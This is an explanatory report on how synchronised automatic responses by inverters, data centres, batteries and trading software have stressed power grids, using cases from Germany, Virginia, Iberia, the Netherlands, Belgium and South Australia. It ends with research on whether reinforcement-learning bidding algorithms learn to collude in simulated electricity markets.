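German engineers found one dangerous common setting before it caused an accident. For several years, the country's connection rules required small solar systems to switch off immediately when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was reasonable while there was little solar power, since a high frequency means a surplus. By 2011, however, the systems with this setting could produce several times 3,000 MW on a sunny day. If the frequency had reached 50.2 Hz, they would have switched off together and turned a modest surplus into a shortage much larger than the reserve. In 2012 the government ordered about 315,000 systems to be refitted, and newer inverters (the devices that connect solar panels to the grid) lower their output gradually instead. The mass disconnection never happened, so its consequences have only been calculated.

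In a real case since then, the grid in Virginia lost demand from data centres rather than supply. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, reconstructs what happened on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line's protection disconnected it and then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared, but each attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the protection cleared all six faults correctly.

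The data centres nevertheless switched about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies, although the grid company had disconnected none of it. Much of the loss came from a rule in the data centres' control systems that typically moves a site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, sixteen seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. If the line's pairs of reconnection attempts had been more than a minute apart, the typical rule would have counted only two dips at a time.

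The effects on the grid were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz within about four minutes, while the voltage rose to 7% above nominal until operators switched off capacitors. The frequency changed so little because the grid covering the eastern half of North America is very large. On the example grid of 120,000 MW·s, a surplus of 1,500 MW would raise the frequency by about 0.31 Hz in the first second.

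PJM, the operator responsible for this part of the grid, reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7.56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres cut their demand by 2,970 MW. The voltage rose because the lines carried less power, and the higher voltage led other data centres to cut another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, and its overall demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. It turned down power stations and brought the imbalance back within its limits after nine minutes. The standards allow 30.

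That loss was larger than the one continental Europe uses to size its fastest reserve. It also created a surplus, which is usually easier to correct than a shortage because most running power stations can reduce output. They have less room to do so when already running near their minimum, as on a sunny spring day.

The second wave in 2026 had the same structure as herding, with voltage in place of price. The first data centres changed the voltage, and the others reacted to that change. None of them needed information about what the rest were doing. The preliminary findings describe protection settings, not learning systems.

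Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Each data centre has good reason to switch to battery power early, because switching costs almost nothing and an interruption can be very expensive. But the industry copied its designs from one campus to the next, and thousands of nearly identical devices now respond to the same voltage dip. He cites NERC's count of two such losses of demand above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW. NERC (2026) has also reviewed crypto-mining sites that reduced their demand during ordinary line faults, so the problem is not confined to one type of building.

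Tariffs cause a mild form of synchronised action every day. In France, a signal at the start of off-peak hours triggers simple switches that turn on electric water heaters, and national demand rises visibly late in the evening. A million 2 kW heaters starting in the same second would add 2,000 MW. In practice, network companies stagger off-peak hours across households, and the operator knows the timetable and can schedule power stations for it, so the rise does not threaten supply.

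Dynamic tariffs make such a peak harder to predict because the cheapest quarter-hour changes from day to day. A dip in the price can lead many homes to use power at once, as in the simulation by Krause and colleagues. The operator can still prepare if it knows the prices in advance and has a good estimate of how many devices follow them. It has much less information about a fleet whose supplier changes the charging rule overnight through a software update.

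### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity, mostly in the south-west, where few conventional power stations were running to control the voltage. Spanish rules required the wind and solar plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Conventional stations were supposed to adjust their absorption to the voltage, but Bialek reports that some delivered less than 75% of what the operator requested.

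About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate. Bialek attributes the first episode, at 12.03, to the controls of a single renewable plant, which the investigators did not name. The second, at 12.19, was a known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe. The operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected transmission lines and reduced exports to France. These measures damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

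Bialek's account of the next minute and a half contains the following losses:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
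| By 12:33:17 | Solar plants at two substations disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | More wind and solar plants disconnect | 928 MW |

These losses total about 3,000 MW, the size of loss the continental reserve exists to cover. But each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. The voltage on the transmission grid stayed below Spain's legal limit of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18. pv magazine reports that many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their grid connection reached the required threshold, some because their protection settings were below the regulatory limits.

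When the frequency fell, load shedding automatically cut off customers. This could not stop the collapse, because it removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage further. Bialek says the blackout would have happened even without the load shedding. A lack of rotating mass was not the cause either. Red Eléctrica says the Spanish grid had more than ENTSO-E recommends, and Bialek agrees that a shortage played no role.

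The investigations cite responses to prices and schedules as a source of stress on the grid. The most specific evidence is a Spanish government committee's finding, reported by Balkan Green Energy News, that voltage rose between 10.30 and 11.10 in the morning while solar output dropped, and that the drop was probably due to negative wholesale prices. The exchange with France switched from exports to imports at the same time. A negative price gives every exposed solar plant its own reason to stop, so this was correlated action in response to a common signal, not herding.

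The solar plants' fixed power factor made a rapid cut in their output harder on the grid. Suppose the plants absorb 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt they produce. If they cut their output by 1,000 MW within a minute, the grid loses 200 megavars of absorption, and the lines that carried their power become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes how the final report illustrates this general point with a rapid cut in solar output after negative prices. ENTSO-E's briefing also notes that some plants changed output about as fast as if they had been switched off.

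Scheduled changes also had an effect. According to Red Eléctrica's own report, the voltage stayed stable through the night until 6.00, when the exchange with France changed. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, adds that changes in market schedules at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations in the past. That observation doesn't identify the cause of the oscillations on 28 April. The review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, Spanish power companies with an interest in how the blame is divided.

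The evidence is thinner closer to the blackout. In early slides, EPRI (2025) shows a frequency step of about 0.05 Hz at 12.30 and suggests that it "may be market interval effect", but also lists curtailment and disconnections as possible causes. The 500 MW drop that began at 12.32 is also consistent with plants following a schedule. Bialek gives no cause for it and says that the exact reasons for some events in that first minute are unknown.

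Price responses probably moved the voltage two hours before the blackout, and they may have added to the stress later, but the investigations do not identify them as the trigger. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) concludes that many factors interacted, including the oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid output reductions and the disconnection of generators. The cascade is evidence that a shared rule can be harmless for years and then add to a collapse when the grid is already under stress. It is not evidence about AI agents, because protection settings and the physics of lightly loaded lines drove it.

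### Price spikes and physical limits

A high price doesn't by itself overload a line or change the frequency. In the earlier auction example, battery A's high offer made electricity much more expensive, but the sellers still covered demand. They would also have covered it if trading programs had pushed up the price by following one another, as long as the power stations and batteries still delivered what the grid needed.

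Grid operators also check the market's result before anyone delivers electricity. In Spain, power stations submit their offers freely and Red Eléctrica does not choose the mix, but it can change the schedules of individual plants after the day-ahead market closes. According to S&P Global, Red Eléctrica reduces the output of renewable plants where the lines cannot carry all their power to consumers. It can also bring in stations that the market did not select. Strategic Energy Europe reports that it scheduled ten stations in this way to control the voltage on 28 April, for separate payment.

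This check is reliable only if its assumptions hold. One of the ten stations reported a fault the evening before and had no replacement. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations assume that every generator meets its legal obligations, but several did not provide the voltage control expected of them. Who was at fault remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica denies any failure, and Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against both the operator and the large generating companies in April 2026.

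The protection the check offers against synchronised software depends on who controls the device. An Australian autobidder only submits bids for a large battery. The market operator's program then sends the battery a target every five minutes, taking the limits of the lines into account. If a hundred autobidders all misjudge evening conditions, they produce an unusual price, but the operator still decides how much power each battery should deliver. A home battery or car charger that follows a tariff operates without a target from the operator. The operator has to forecast what a million of these devices will do, and if the forecast is wrong, it finds out when the grid frequency shifts or a transformer is overloaded.

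## What has correlated automated trading done in electricity markets?

Grid operators and regulators have documented two cases, in Germany in June 2019 and in the Netherlands in 2024, in which many market participants responded to the same price signal and unbalanced the grid. Neither caused a blackout. None of the conduct the German regulator later objected to required automation, but the Dutch plants switched on and off within minutes, which in practice requires software.

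### What the shares of automated trading measure

EPEX SPOT's figures for 2024 put automated trading at 86% of trades and 68% of volume. If both figures describe the same trades, the average manual trade was nearly three times as large as the average automated one, so automation looks more dominant when measured by number of trades than by megawatt-hours.

Trading firms also publish their own trade counts. BD Energy, founded in 2022, claims more than 1.8 million trades, according to Dünya. That is roughly a thousand a day across 25 price zones, but the count doesn't measure the firm's share of any market. The Australian figures on battery software measure capacity in megawatts, so a product can have a large share even if its batteries rarely trade.

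A battery's owner can make money without trading, by departing from the declared schedule and collecting the imbalance price for the difference. None of these numbers covers this, because the exchange never receives an order. The Dutch batteries and solar parks earned their money this way, so even a perfect count of automated orders would have missed them.

### Germany, June 2019

In Germany, every supplier and trader belongs to a balancing group, an account in which supply and consumption must match in each quarter-hour. If the group falls short, the company responsible for it pays the imbalance price for the missing energy. A shortfall should cost more than buying the energy on the exchange, because otherwise the company has no financial reason to buy it there.

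On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, leaving a power shortfall uncovered in Germany probably cost less than buying power on the intraday market. *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), a first analysis by Germany's four transmission operators, estimated that intraday prices were well above the imbalance price on all three days. Contracts for single quarter-hours reached €1,300 per megawatt-hour while the hourly price stayed moderate, and the formula for the imbalance price used only the hourly price.

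Suppose a company is 50 megawatt-hours short in one quarter-hour, when the exchange price is €1,300 per megawatt-hour and the imbalance price is, say, €300. Buying the energy would cost €65,000, while leaving the shortfall uncovered would cost €15,000. A trader with no electricity could sell 50 megawatt-hours on the exchange, deliver nothing, pay the imbalance price and keep €50,000.

Two other rules held the imbalance price down. The auction for reserve favoured suppliers who asked little for the energy they would deliver, and those low prices fed into the imbalance price. A surcharge of at least €100 applied only once the operators had activated 80% of certain reserves. Imports, emergency purchases and cuts in factories' demand did not count towards the 80%, so the surcharge was less likely to apply when the operators relied on them.

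The federal government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Bundesregierung, 2019), says that the need for balancing power exceeded the reserve on all three days. Neither the reply nor the operators' analysis gives a peak in megawatts. Germany had enough power stations. On 25 June, another 7,000 MW of generation and flexible demand was available on the market, day-ahead prices were moderate and the lines were in their normal state. Clean Energy Wire's *German power grid strained at several moments in June, cause unclear* reports that the operators nevertheless called the situation "very tense".

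The grid operators and the government disagreed about how much forecast errors contributed to the imbalances. The operators attributed much of the imbalance on 6 and 12 June to a fast-moving storm front that caused errors in wind forecasts and, to a lesser extent, solar forecasts. On 12 June, the exchange was also down for maintenance from 9 to 10 a.m., just as solar output was rising, so traders could correct for forecast errors only through direct deals with each other. The government replied in August that forecast errors by renewable operators did not explain the deviations. Both could be partly right, since a bad forecast can create an imbalance that the price formula then gives no one a reason to correct. The clearest case is 25 June, when the grid operators found no unusual forecast errors and concluded that trading behaviour had been decisive.

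The operators bought electricity on the exchange to fill the gap, and later asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered it. If a seller had nothing to deliver, the purchase moved the shortage into that seller's account and left the grid as short as before. The purchase may also have raised the quarter-hour price and made another sale without delivery more attractive.

The energy regulator then examined more than 100 million trading and balancing records. It opened proceedings against three companies and fined two, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021). Shortly before delivery, the two had offered electricity that they did not have and did not intend to obtain. Energi Danmark was fined €200,000 for eight instances and Optimax Energy €175,000 for seven, though both could still appeal. At the example's margin of €1,000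 per megawatt-hour, 200 megawatt-hours of such sales would earn back the larger fine.

The rules changed in stages. The operators brought forward a planned increase in reserve, including about 1,000 MW more of the slower type. At the end of July 2019, Germany returned to its older method of awarding reserve contracts, and the government reported that imbalance prices rose noticeably and companies managed their accounts better. In December, the regulator adopted three rules for how companies must manage their balancing groups (Eriksen, 2019, *German grid agency strengthens supply security after strains in June*).

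A change in May 2020 addressed the incentive itself. Bundesnetzagentur's *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) tied the imbalance price mainly to quarter-hour exchange prices, with a mark-up when the country is short of electricity and a mark-down when it has a surplus. In the example, a company that left its gap open would now pay more than about €1,300 instead of €300.

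The German case is correlated action, because each company could compare two prices and decide to stay short without knowing what the others were doing. There may also have been some herding if shortages and emergency purchases drove the quarter-hour price higher, but the official accounts do not measure it. They do not mention algorithms either. Both a program and a trader with a spreadsheet could easily follow the rule "sell if the exchange pays more than the expected imbalance price".

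### Oscillations in the Dutch balancing market

The Dutch transmission operator, TenneT, invites companies to depart from their schedules when this helps the grid. It publishes the current imbalance, and a company that sees a surplus can charge a battery or switch off a solar park and earn money from the difference. This practice, which TenneT's *Balancing markets* calls passive balancing, saves money because TenneT has to activate less of its own reserve.

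However, the signal arrives a few minutes late. TenneT's *Balance delta* described a table of one-minute snapshots, updated every minute, with an unavoidable delay. The reward for following the signal can be large. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) reports that TenneT calculates reserve prices every four seconds and that the most extreme of them sets the imbalance price for the whole quarter-hour.

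In a hypothetical example of the delay's effect, the grid has a steady surplus of 300 MW, and the published figure is three minutes old. Batteries with a combined 800 MW always charge at full power when the published figure shows a surplus and otherwise stay idle.

| Minute | Published balance | Batteries | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0 MW | idle | +300 MW |
| 3–5 | +300 MW | charging | −500 MW |
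| 6–8 | −500 MW | idle | +300 MW |
| 9–11 | +300 MW | charging | −500 MW |
| 12–14 | −500 MW | idle | +300 MW |

Charging at 300 MW would have balanced the grid. Instead, the batteries charge too much and turn a modest surplus into a larger shortage. Because they respond to old data, they keep charging for three minutes after the surplus has gone. The balance averages −20 MW over the quarter-hour, which looks nearly balanced, but the grid was always at least 300 MW out of balance.

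TenneT's automatic reserve can make this worse. Since 2023, it has had to reach full power within five minutes, while many batteries need only seconds. The batteries have already turned the surplus into a shortage while the reserve that TenneT activated against the surplus is still ramping up. TenneT told the industry that fluctuations reinforce themselves when the market reacts faster than the reserve.

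In March 2025, the Dutch grid operators sent the regulator ACM a proposal, Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*. One of its charts shows the measured national balance swinging with an amplitude of 1,000 MW between 8 and 10 a.m. Four large customers or power plants switched on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The operators consider weather an unlikely explanation because all four switched at the same time.

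The proposal also measures how far the balance in single minutes strayed from the quarter-hour average. This is useful because the quarter-hour average alone can hide a swing entirely, as in the example. The average difference rose from around 40 MW in November and December 2023 to 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of this 50% increase could be seasonal, because solar parks produce much more in July than in winter, and the operators saw fast switching mainly when power was in surplus and the price for reducing output was low.

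According to the operators, the swings were large enough to affect the frequency across Europe, and TenneT's European counterparts complained repeatedly. The swings also changed prices in the Netherlands. When TenneT has to correct in both directions within a quarter-hour, it may declare regulation state 2 and set two imbalance prices. Companies that are short pay the higher price and those with a surplus receive the lower one, so departing from the schedule tends to lose money either way. According to ACM's *Codebesluit transparantie dubbele prijsstelling onbalansverrekening*, TenneT tries to use a single price as often as it can. On extreme days in the grid operators' data, the share of state 2 reached 75%.

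This should discourage the behaviour that causes it, and an association of large electricity users reported that its members were reacting less than before because doing so was no longer profitable. But the swings continued. A battery's software has to act before anyone knows whether the quarter-hour will end with one price or two, and others may bear most of the cost of a wrong guess.

It is less clear whose plants were responsible. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, from Delft University of Technology, attributes the oscillations to the sudden, simultaneous use of passive balancing by home batteries and names the supplier Zonneplan as an example of the business model. The industry associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL accepted that the oscillations were real and put them at 1,000 to 1,500 MW within a few minutes, but said nobody knew exactly where the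 oscillations came from. The associations mention renewable plants as well as storage, so batteries were probably only part of the cause.

The later swings count as herding, regardless of who started them. Batteries that respond to the original surplus are following a common signal, but once they have produced a shortage, the next responses are to what other batteries did. This mechanism is close to the delayed feedback that Roozbehani and colleagues modelled. The documents contain no information about the type of software the plants used.

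### TenneT's response

At 9 a.m. on 3 December 2024, TenneT increased the delay in its published figures to five minutes. Although delay had caused the problem, TenneT expected fewer companies to act on figures that old, which would help. In the example, raising the delay from three minutes to five would by itself leave the swing at 800 MW and only make each phase longer, but the reserve could probably follow a slower swing more easily. TenneT reported in February 2025 that the oscillations had become somewhat smaller but were still more than it could manage well.

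The grid operators then proposed limiting how fast a plant could change its output in response to the published balance. The limit would be 20% of capacity a minute, or 100 MW a minute for plants larger than 500 MW. At 20%, a battery would need five minutes to go from idle to full power, about as long as the automatic reserve takes. The limit would not apply to a company correcting its own portfolio or following an instruction from the grid operator.

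Under this limit, the balance in the example would still swing between +300 and −340 MW, but it would never change by more than 160 MW in a minute, so the reserve would have a much better chance of keeping up. The limit applies to each plant separately, so 5,000 MW of batteries could still change their combined output by 1,000 MW a minute, which shows why the industry associations doubted that the limit would last. They also doubted that TenneT could enforce it, because it is hard to prove that a battery was responding to the published figures and not correcting its owner's portfolio.

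The associations preferred faster information, because companies that could see the balance in real time would stop charging when the surplus disappeared. TenneT agreed that this would prevent the overshoot but feared that some companies would use the figures to create an imbalance they could profit from. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, has prepared for a similar problem by reserving the right to interrupt its real-time price publication if publication harms the security of supply or makes the power system less predictable (Fingrid, 2025).

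### Belgium's longer experience

Belgium shows that automatic responses to a published signal can also help. Until the end of 2011, its grid operator, Elia, used two imbalance prices, so companies whose position relieved a shortage had little reason to keep it. In severe imbalances, they often went back to their schedules and made the shortage worse. In 2012, Elia introduced a single price that rewards any deviation in the helpful direction.

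Greenhouse owners responded within months by adjusting their small gas-fired plants to Elia's real-time figures. These plants produce heat and electricity, and had a total capacity of about 500 MW. Tolstrup and colleagues report that the adjustments supplied up to 200 MW of support. Elia had not planned this, but found it useful enough to change its contracts so that larger companies would join in. Hebb, one of the three researchers, presented the Belgian model for Elia in 2017, so the favourable account comes partly from someone who worked on the model.

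Elia published the imbalance every few seconds, which left less room for overshoot than the Dutch delay did. It also restricted passive balancing to companies with physical plants. Purely financial traders could all make the same mistake at once, and Elia would have no plant to order back to its schedule.

Batteries are causing a new problem in Belgium, even though information arrives faster there. Elia pays for the energy delivered in each quarter-hour, regardless of when in that period it arrives. The price becomes easier to predict as the quarter-hour goes on, so a battery can wait until the last few minutes and then discharge at full power. A 100 MW battery that runs for the final three minutes delivers 5 megawatt-hours, the same as running at 20 MW for the whole quarter-hour. Its owner earns the same in both cases, but the grid has to absorb a jump of 100 MW.

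If many batteries wait in this way, they produce a synchronised step near the end of the period. Elia is considering ramp limits for batteries and plans to publish price forecasts to avoid oscillations. Tolstrup and colleagues expect companies to respond to imbalance prices even where the law forbids it, because the ban is hard to enforce.

### Steps that ordinary schedules cause

Some sudden changes at the end of a trading period happen because demand changes gradually while companies trade electricity in blocks of constant power, not because algorithms react to prices.

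Suppose demand falls steadily by 100 MW a minute late in the evening, and power stations exactly follow hourly contracts that match each hour's average demand. By the end of an hour, demand is 3,000 MW below that average, so the grid has a surplus of the same size. When the next contract begins, supply drops by 6,000 MW and the surplus becomes a shortage of 3,000 MW. The grid's frequency therefore rises just before the hour changes and falls just after, even though every company has kept to its schedule.

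With quarter-hour contracts, the same calculation gives 750 MW on either side. The European day-ahead market's move to 15-minute products in 2025 should therefore make these steps smaller but four times as frequent. Real power stations also take several minutes to change output, which smooths the steps. Batteries can respond faster, and if their software follows the schedule to the second, they make the real steps more abrupt and closer to those in the example.

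A frequency deviation at the turn of the hour is therefore poor evidence of herding. The 1,000 MW Dutch swings are harder to attribute to schedule changes, which happen only once every quarter-hour, because the swings reversed within minutes and continued for two hours.

### South Australia, 21 June 2026

Batteries with similar aims do not always act alike. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the electricity price in South Australia twice reached the market's cap of A$20,300 per megawatt-hour, which gave batteries a strong reason to discharge. Heynes (2026), in *'Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time'*, describes very different results among 15 large batteries. The Mannum battery earned an estimated A$151,740, the Templers battery lost A$35,410, and two batteries were charging while the price was at the cap.

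The figures come from NEMPulse, an open-data dashboard, not from the market operator's settlement data. The article also gives inconsistent charging rates. It says one battery was charging at 95 MW, but later gives averages of 3.5 MW for Templers and 1.4 MW for Lake Bonney. The A$35,410 loss at Templers fits the 3.5 MW average. At the price cap, that amount buys about 1.7 MWh, roughly what a battery uses when charging at 3.5 MW for half an hour. At 95 MW, it would have used that much in just over a minute. The 95 MW figure may be a momentary reading taken while a battery was still reducing its charging rate.

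Sahand Karimi, who runs the battery software company OptiGrid, explains in the article why a battery might charge at such a price. Its software may forecast an even better price later and bid to charge at almost any price. If the price then jumps unexpectedly, the market operator accepts that bid. A battery may also be following its charging target from the previous five-minute interval, or charging because of an instruction or for maintenance. Karimi sells bidding software, so he has an interest in attributing the differences to software quality.

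The results still suggest that differences in bids and stored energy can keep batteries from acting in unison, even when the price gives them all the same strong reason to sell. But the results cover only one evening, and revenue is an imperfect measure of behaviour because two batteries running the same software can earn very different amounts if one is nearly empty when the price rises.

### How much of this is due to automation?

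None of these accounts isolates the effect of automation on the risk to the whole system. In its published findings, the German regulator names companies and describes their trades, but does not compare automated traders with manual ones. If its trading records identify which orders came from programs, a researcher could in principle use them to check whether programs went short more often than people when the gap between the exchange price and the expected imbalance price was the same. Manual and automated trading both had large shares of EPEX volume around that time, so there were probably many trades of both kinds to compare.

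The Dutch case offers better evidence that automation matters, because people could hardly have switched large plants that quickly for two hours. Tolstrup and colleagues say more generally that companies need automation to use signals that change so often, and that publishing them frequently can contribute to overshoot. But the number of fast plants and the use of software to control them grew over the same period, so a rise in the size of the swings could be due to either or both.

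The closest thing to an experiment came on the morning of 3 December 2024, when TenneT lengthened the delay on its signal while the batteries, solar parks and programs stayed the same. Comparing the swings just before and after that date, on days with similar weather, would give an estimate of how much they depended on the signal. TenneT told the industry that there had been an improvement but gave no figure. To measure how much software contributed, it would also need to know which plants were responding to the signal and how their decisions were made.

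## Can bidding algorithms learn to collude in electricity markets?

In simulated electricity markets, programs that learn to bid by trial and error have kept prices high and retaliated when a rival undercut them, without being told to. Researchers disagree about how many of these results are collusion. Some of the high prices come from market power that a seller would use even without colluding, and others come from programs that failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

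### When undercutting does not pay

The two batteries in the earlier auction could both keep their price at €140 because undercutting risked retaliation from the other. In that calculation, profit tomorrow was worth as much as profit today. The general condition uses a discount factor, δ, the value today of one euro earned in the next auction. This factor is below 1 because money earns interest and the rivals might not meet again.

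Suppose a seller earns C in each auction while everybody asks the high price, D in the one auction in which it undercuts, and N in every later auction, once the others have returned to competitive prices. Keeping the high price is worth C / (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δ · N / (1 − δ). The seller has no reason to undercut if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Battery B earns €800 per period while it keeps the high price (C), €1,580 in the period when it undercuts (D), and nothing in later periods (N). Keeping the high price is therefore more profitable only if the discount factor δ is above 780/1,580, or about 0.49. If δ is 0.9, keeping the high price is worth €8,000 in total and undercutting is worth €1,580, so B keeps the high price. If δ is 0.4, keeping it is worth only €1,333, so B undercuts.

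The threshold rises with the number of sellers. If ten such batteries shared the same 20 MW, each would earn €160 an evening at a price of €140 but could earn €1,580 by undercutting, and the threshold would be 0.90. It also rises if rivals are slow to react. If B could undercut for 30 evenings before A reacted, the threshold for the two batteries would be 0.98. A punishment as short as one evening at €60, followed by a return to €140, is enough to deter B if δ is at least 0.975.

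A company that bids every day easily meets these conditions, since an interest rate of 10% a year gives a daily δ of 0.9997. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion. Noticing that a rival has undercut is a bigger obstacle, because wind and demand also move the price, and reaching a high price in the first place is harder still. The conditions show only that high prices can last once they exist. Competition can last too, whatever δ is, because two sellers who compete every evening have no reason to change. Managers could agree on €140 in a phone call, but separate programs would have to reach that price through their bids.

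### Measuring the result

Researchers usually report how close the programs' profits come to those of a monopoly:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A single owner of both batteries would ask just under the gas plant's €150, say €149, and earn €890 per battery. If both batteries ask €140, each earns €800, so the index is 800/890, or 0.90.

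The result depends on which profit counts as competitive. Some studies use the profit sellers would earn by bidding at cost. Others use the profit in a Nash equilibrium, where each seller's bid is the most profitable one given the others' bids. The two can differ a lot when capacity is scarce. On the colder evening in the earlier example, battery A could bid €149 without coordinating with B, and the two batteries would together earn €3,115, as much as a joint owner could. Measured against bids at cost, the index would be 1 even without coordination.

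### How a program can learn to punish

The current debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let programs set prices against each other in a simulated market for ordinary goods. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge after every combination of last round's prices. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random, then moved the estimate for the price it chose a little towards what it earned. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

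The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price.

A simple rule can produce this pattern. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners arrived at "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a price after a good round and changing it after a bad one. Suppose B undercuts A. A switches to the low price after its bad round, while B keeps the low price after its good one. Both now earn little, so both switch back to the high price. Undercutting has brought B one good round followed by one bad one, as in the calculation with a single evening at €60. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a proof by Bertrand and others that Q-learners that remember one round can converge to this rule in a repeated prisoner's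 dilemma, where the only two actions are cooperating and undercutting.

Whether algorithms collude also depends on the auction rules. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learners colluded in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a uniform-price electricity auction, a wind farm's low offer hardly ever affects what it is paid, as in a second-price auction, but a battery near the margin may set its own price, as in a first-price auction. Results from either format therefore don't carry over directly to uniform-price auctions.

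### Four generators on a small grid

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, is the most thorough test for electricity. It simulates a grid with seven buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Four generators learn to bid against each other to supply demand that does not respond to price. When a line is full, the price can differ from bus to bus.

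Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the generators in 18 settings, which combine two versions of the grid (with and without line limits), three levels of demand (66, 85 and 96 MW) and three degrees of difference in costs. The four generators can produce 157 MW in total, so without line limits any three of them could meet even the highest demand. If a line reaches its limit, a local generator can become indispensable.

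Each bid starts at the generator's true cost and rises with output in twelve steps. The program sets only the slope. With a cost of €20 and a slope of 100, for example, the bid is €70 at half the generator's capacity. After each round, the program receives its own generator's output and profit and the price at every bus, but not the other bids.

Each generator has an actor neural network that chooses its bids and critic networks that estimate how profitable those bids will be in the long run. Training lasted 100,000 market rounds in each setting. The generators bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, and the randomness then faded out, so their bids in the last 10,000 rounds reflected what they had learned.

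Prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them. With limits, the markup tended to be larger when demand was higher and the generators' costs were more alike. This pattern by itself suggests market power. To look for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three settings with line limits in which prices were fairly stable, bids were not simply at their maximum, and at least one generator could have gained in the short run by changing its bid. They then ran three tests.

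The first test forces one generator to maximise its immediate profit against the others' latest bids. If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, the others should bid lower for a while, reducing the deviator's profit, and then return to their old bids.

In the second test, the researchers retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits. They expected lower prices, because collusion should be much harder to sustain when generators have little record of past undercutting and later profits barely affect their bids.

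The third test starts from the learned bids and lets each generator in turn switch to whatever bid earns it the most at that moment. If the generators were colluding, the first to switch should gain initially but end up worse off as the others switch too.

| Setting | Forced deviation | Without memory and foresight | Repeated switching to the best bid | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, very different costs | All three rivals bid lower, then recover | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Early gains, then mostly lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
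| Low demand, moderately different costs | Two rivals bid lower, one hardly reacts | Bids stay high, punishment disappears | Early gains, then lower profits for all | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, very different costs | No clear punishment | Bids hardly change | No such pattern | Market power |

In the second setting, the generator that hardly reacted may have been free-riding. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the other two could punish the deviator well enough without its help, and joining in with lower bids would have cost it money.

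### Why prices stayed high without memory

Some bids in the second test fell as expected, but others rose, and there was no general move towards competition. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this mainly to full power lines. When a line is full and consumers need a particular generator, it can charge a high price whether or not its program has a memory of the previous day, just as battery A could on the cold evening. Demand and costs also stayed the same in every round, so a program could settle on a profitable bid without a long history.

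They still count the second test as supporting collusion in the two low-demand settings, because the punishment disappeared. This support is weak because a program with no record of the past can hardly react to it, so the punishment would have disappeared whether or not it had been holding prices up. Most of the evidence for collusion comes from the first and third tests, which together show that these generators had learned to retaliate and that a general return to short-run bidding would have cost them money. Those two tests do not show how much of the markup depended on retaliation, and the second test suggests that much of it did not.

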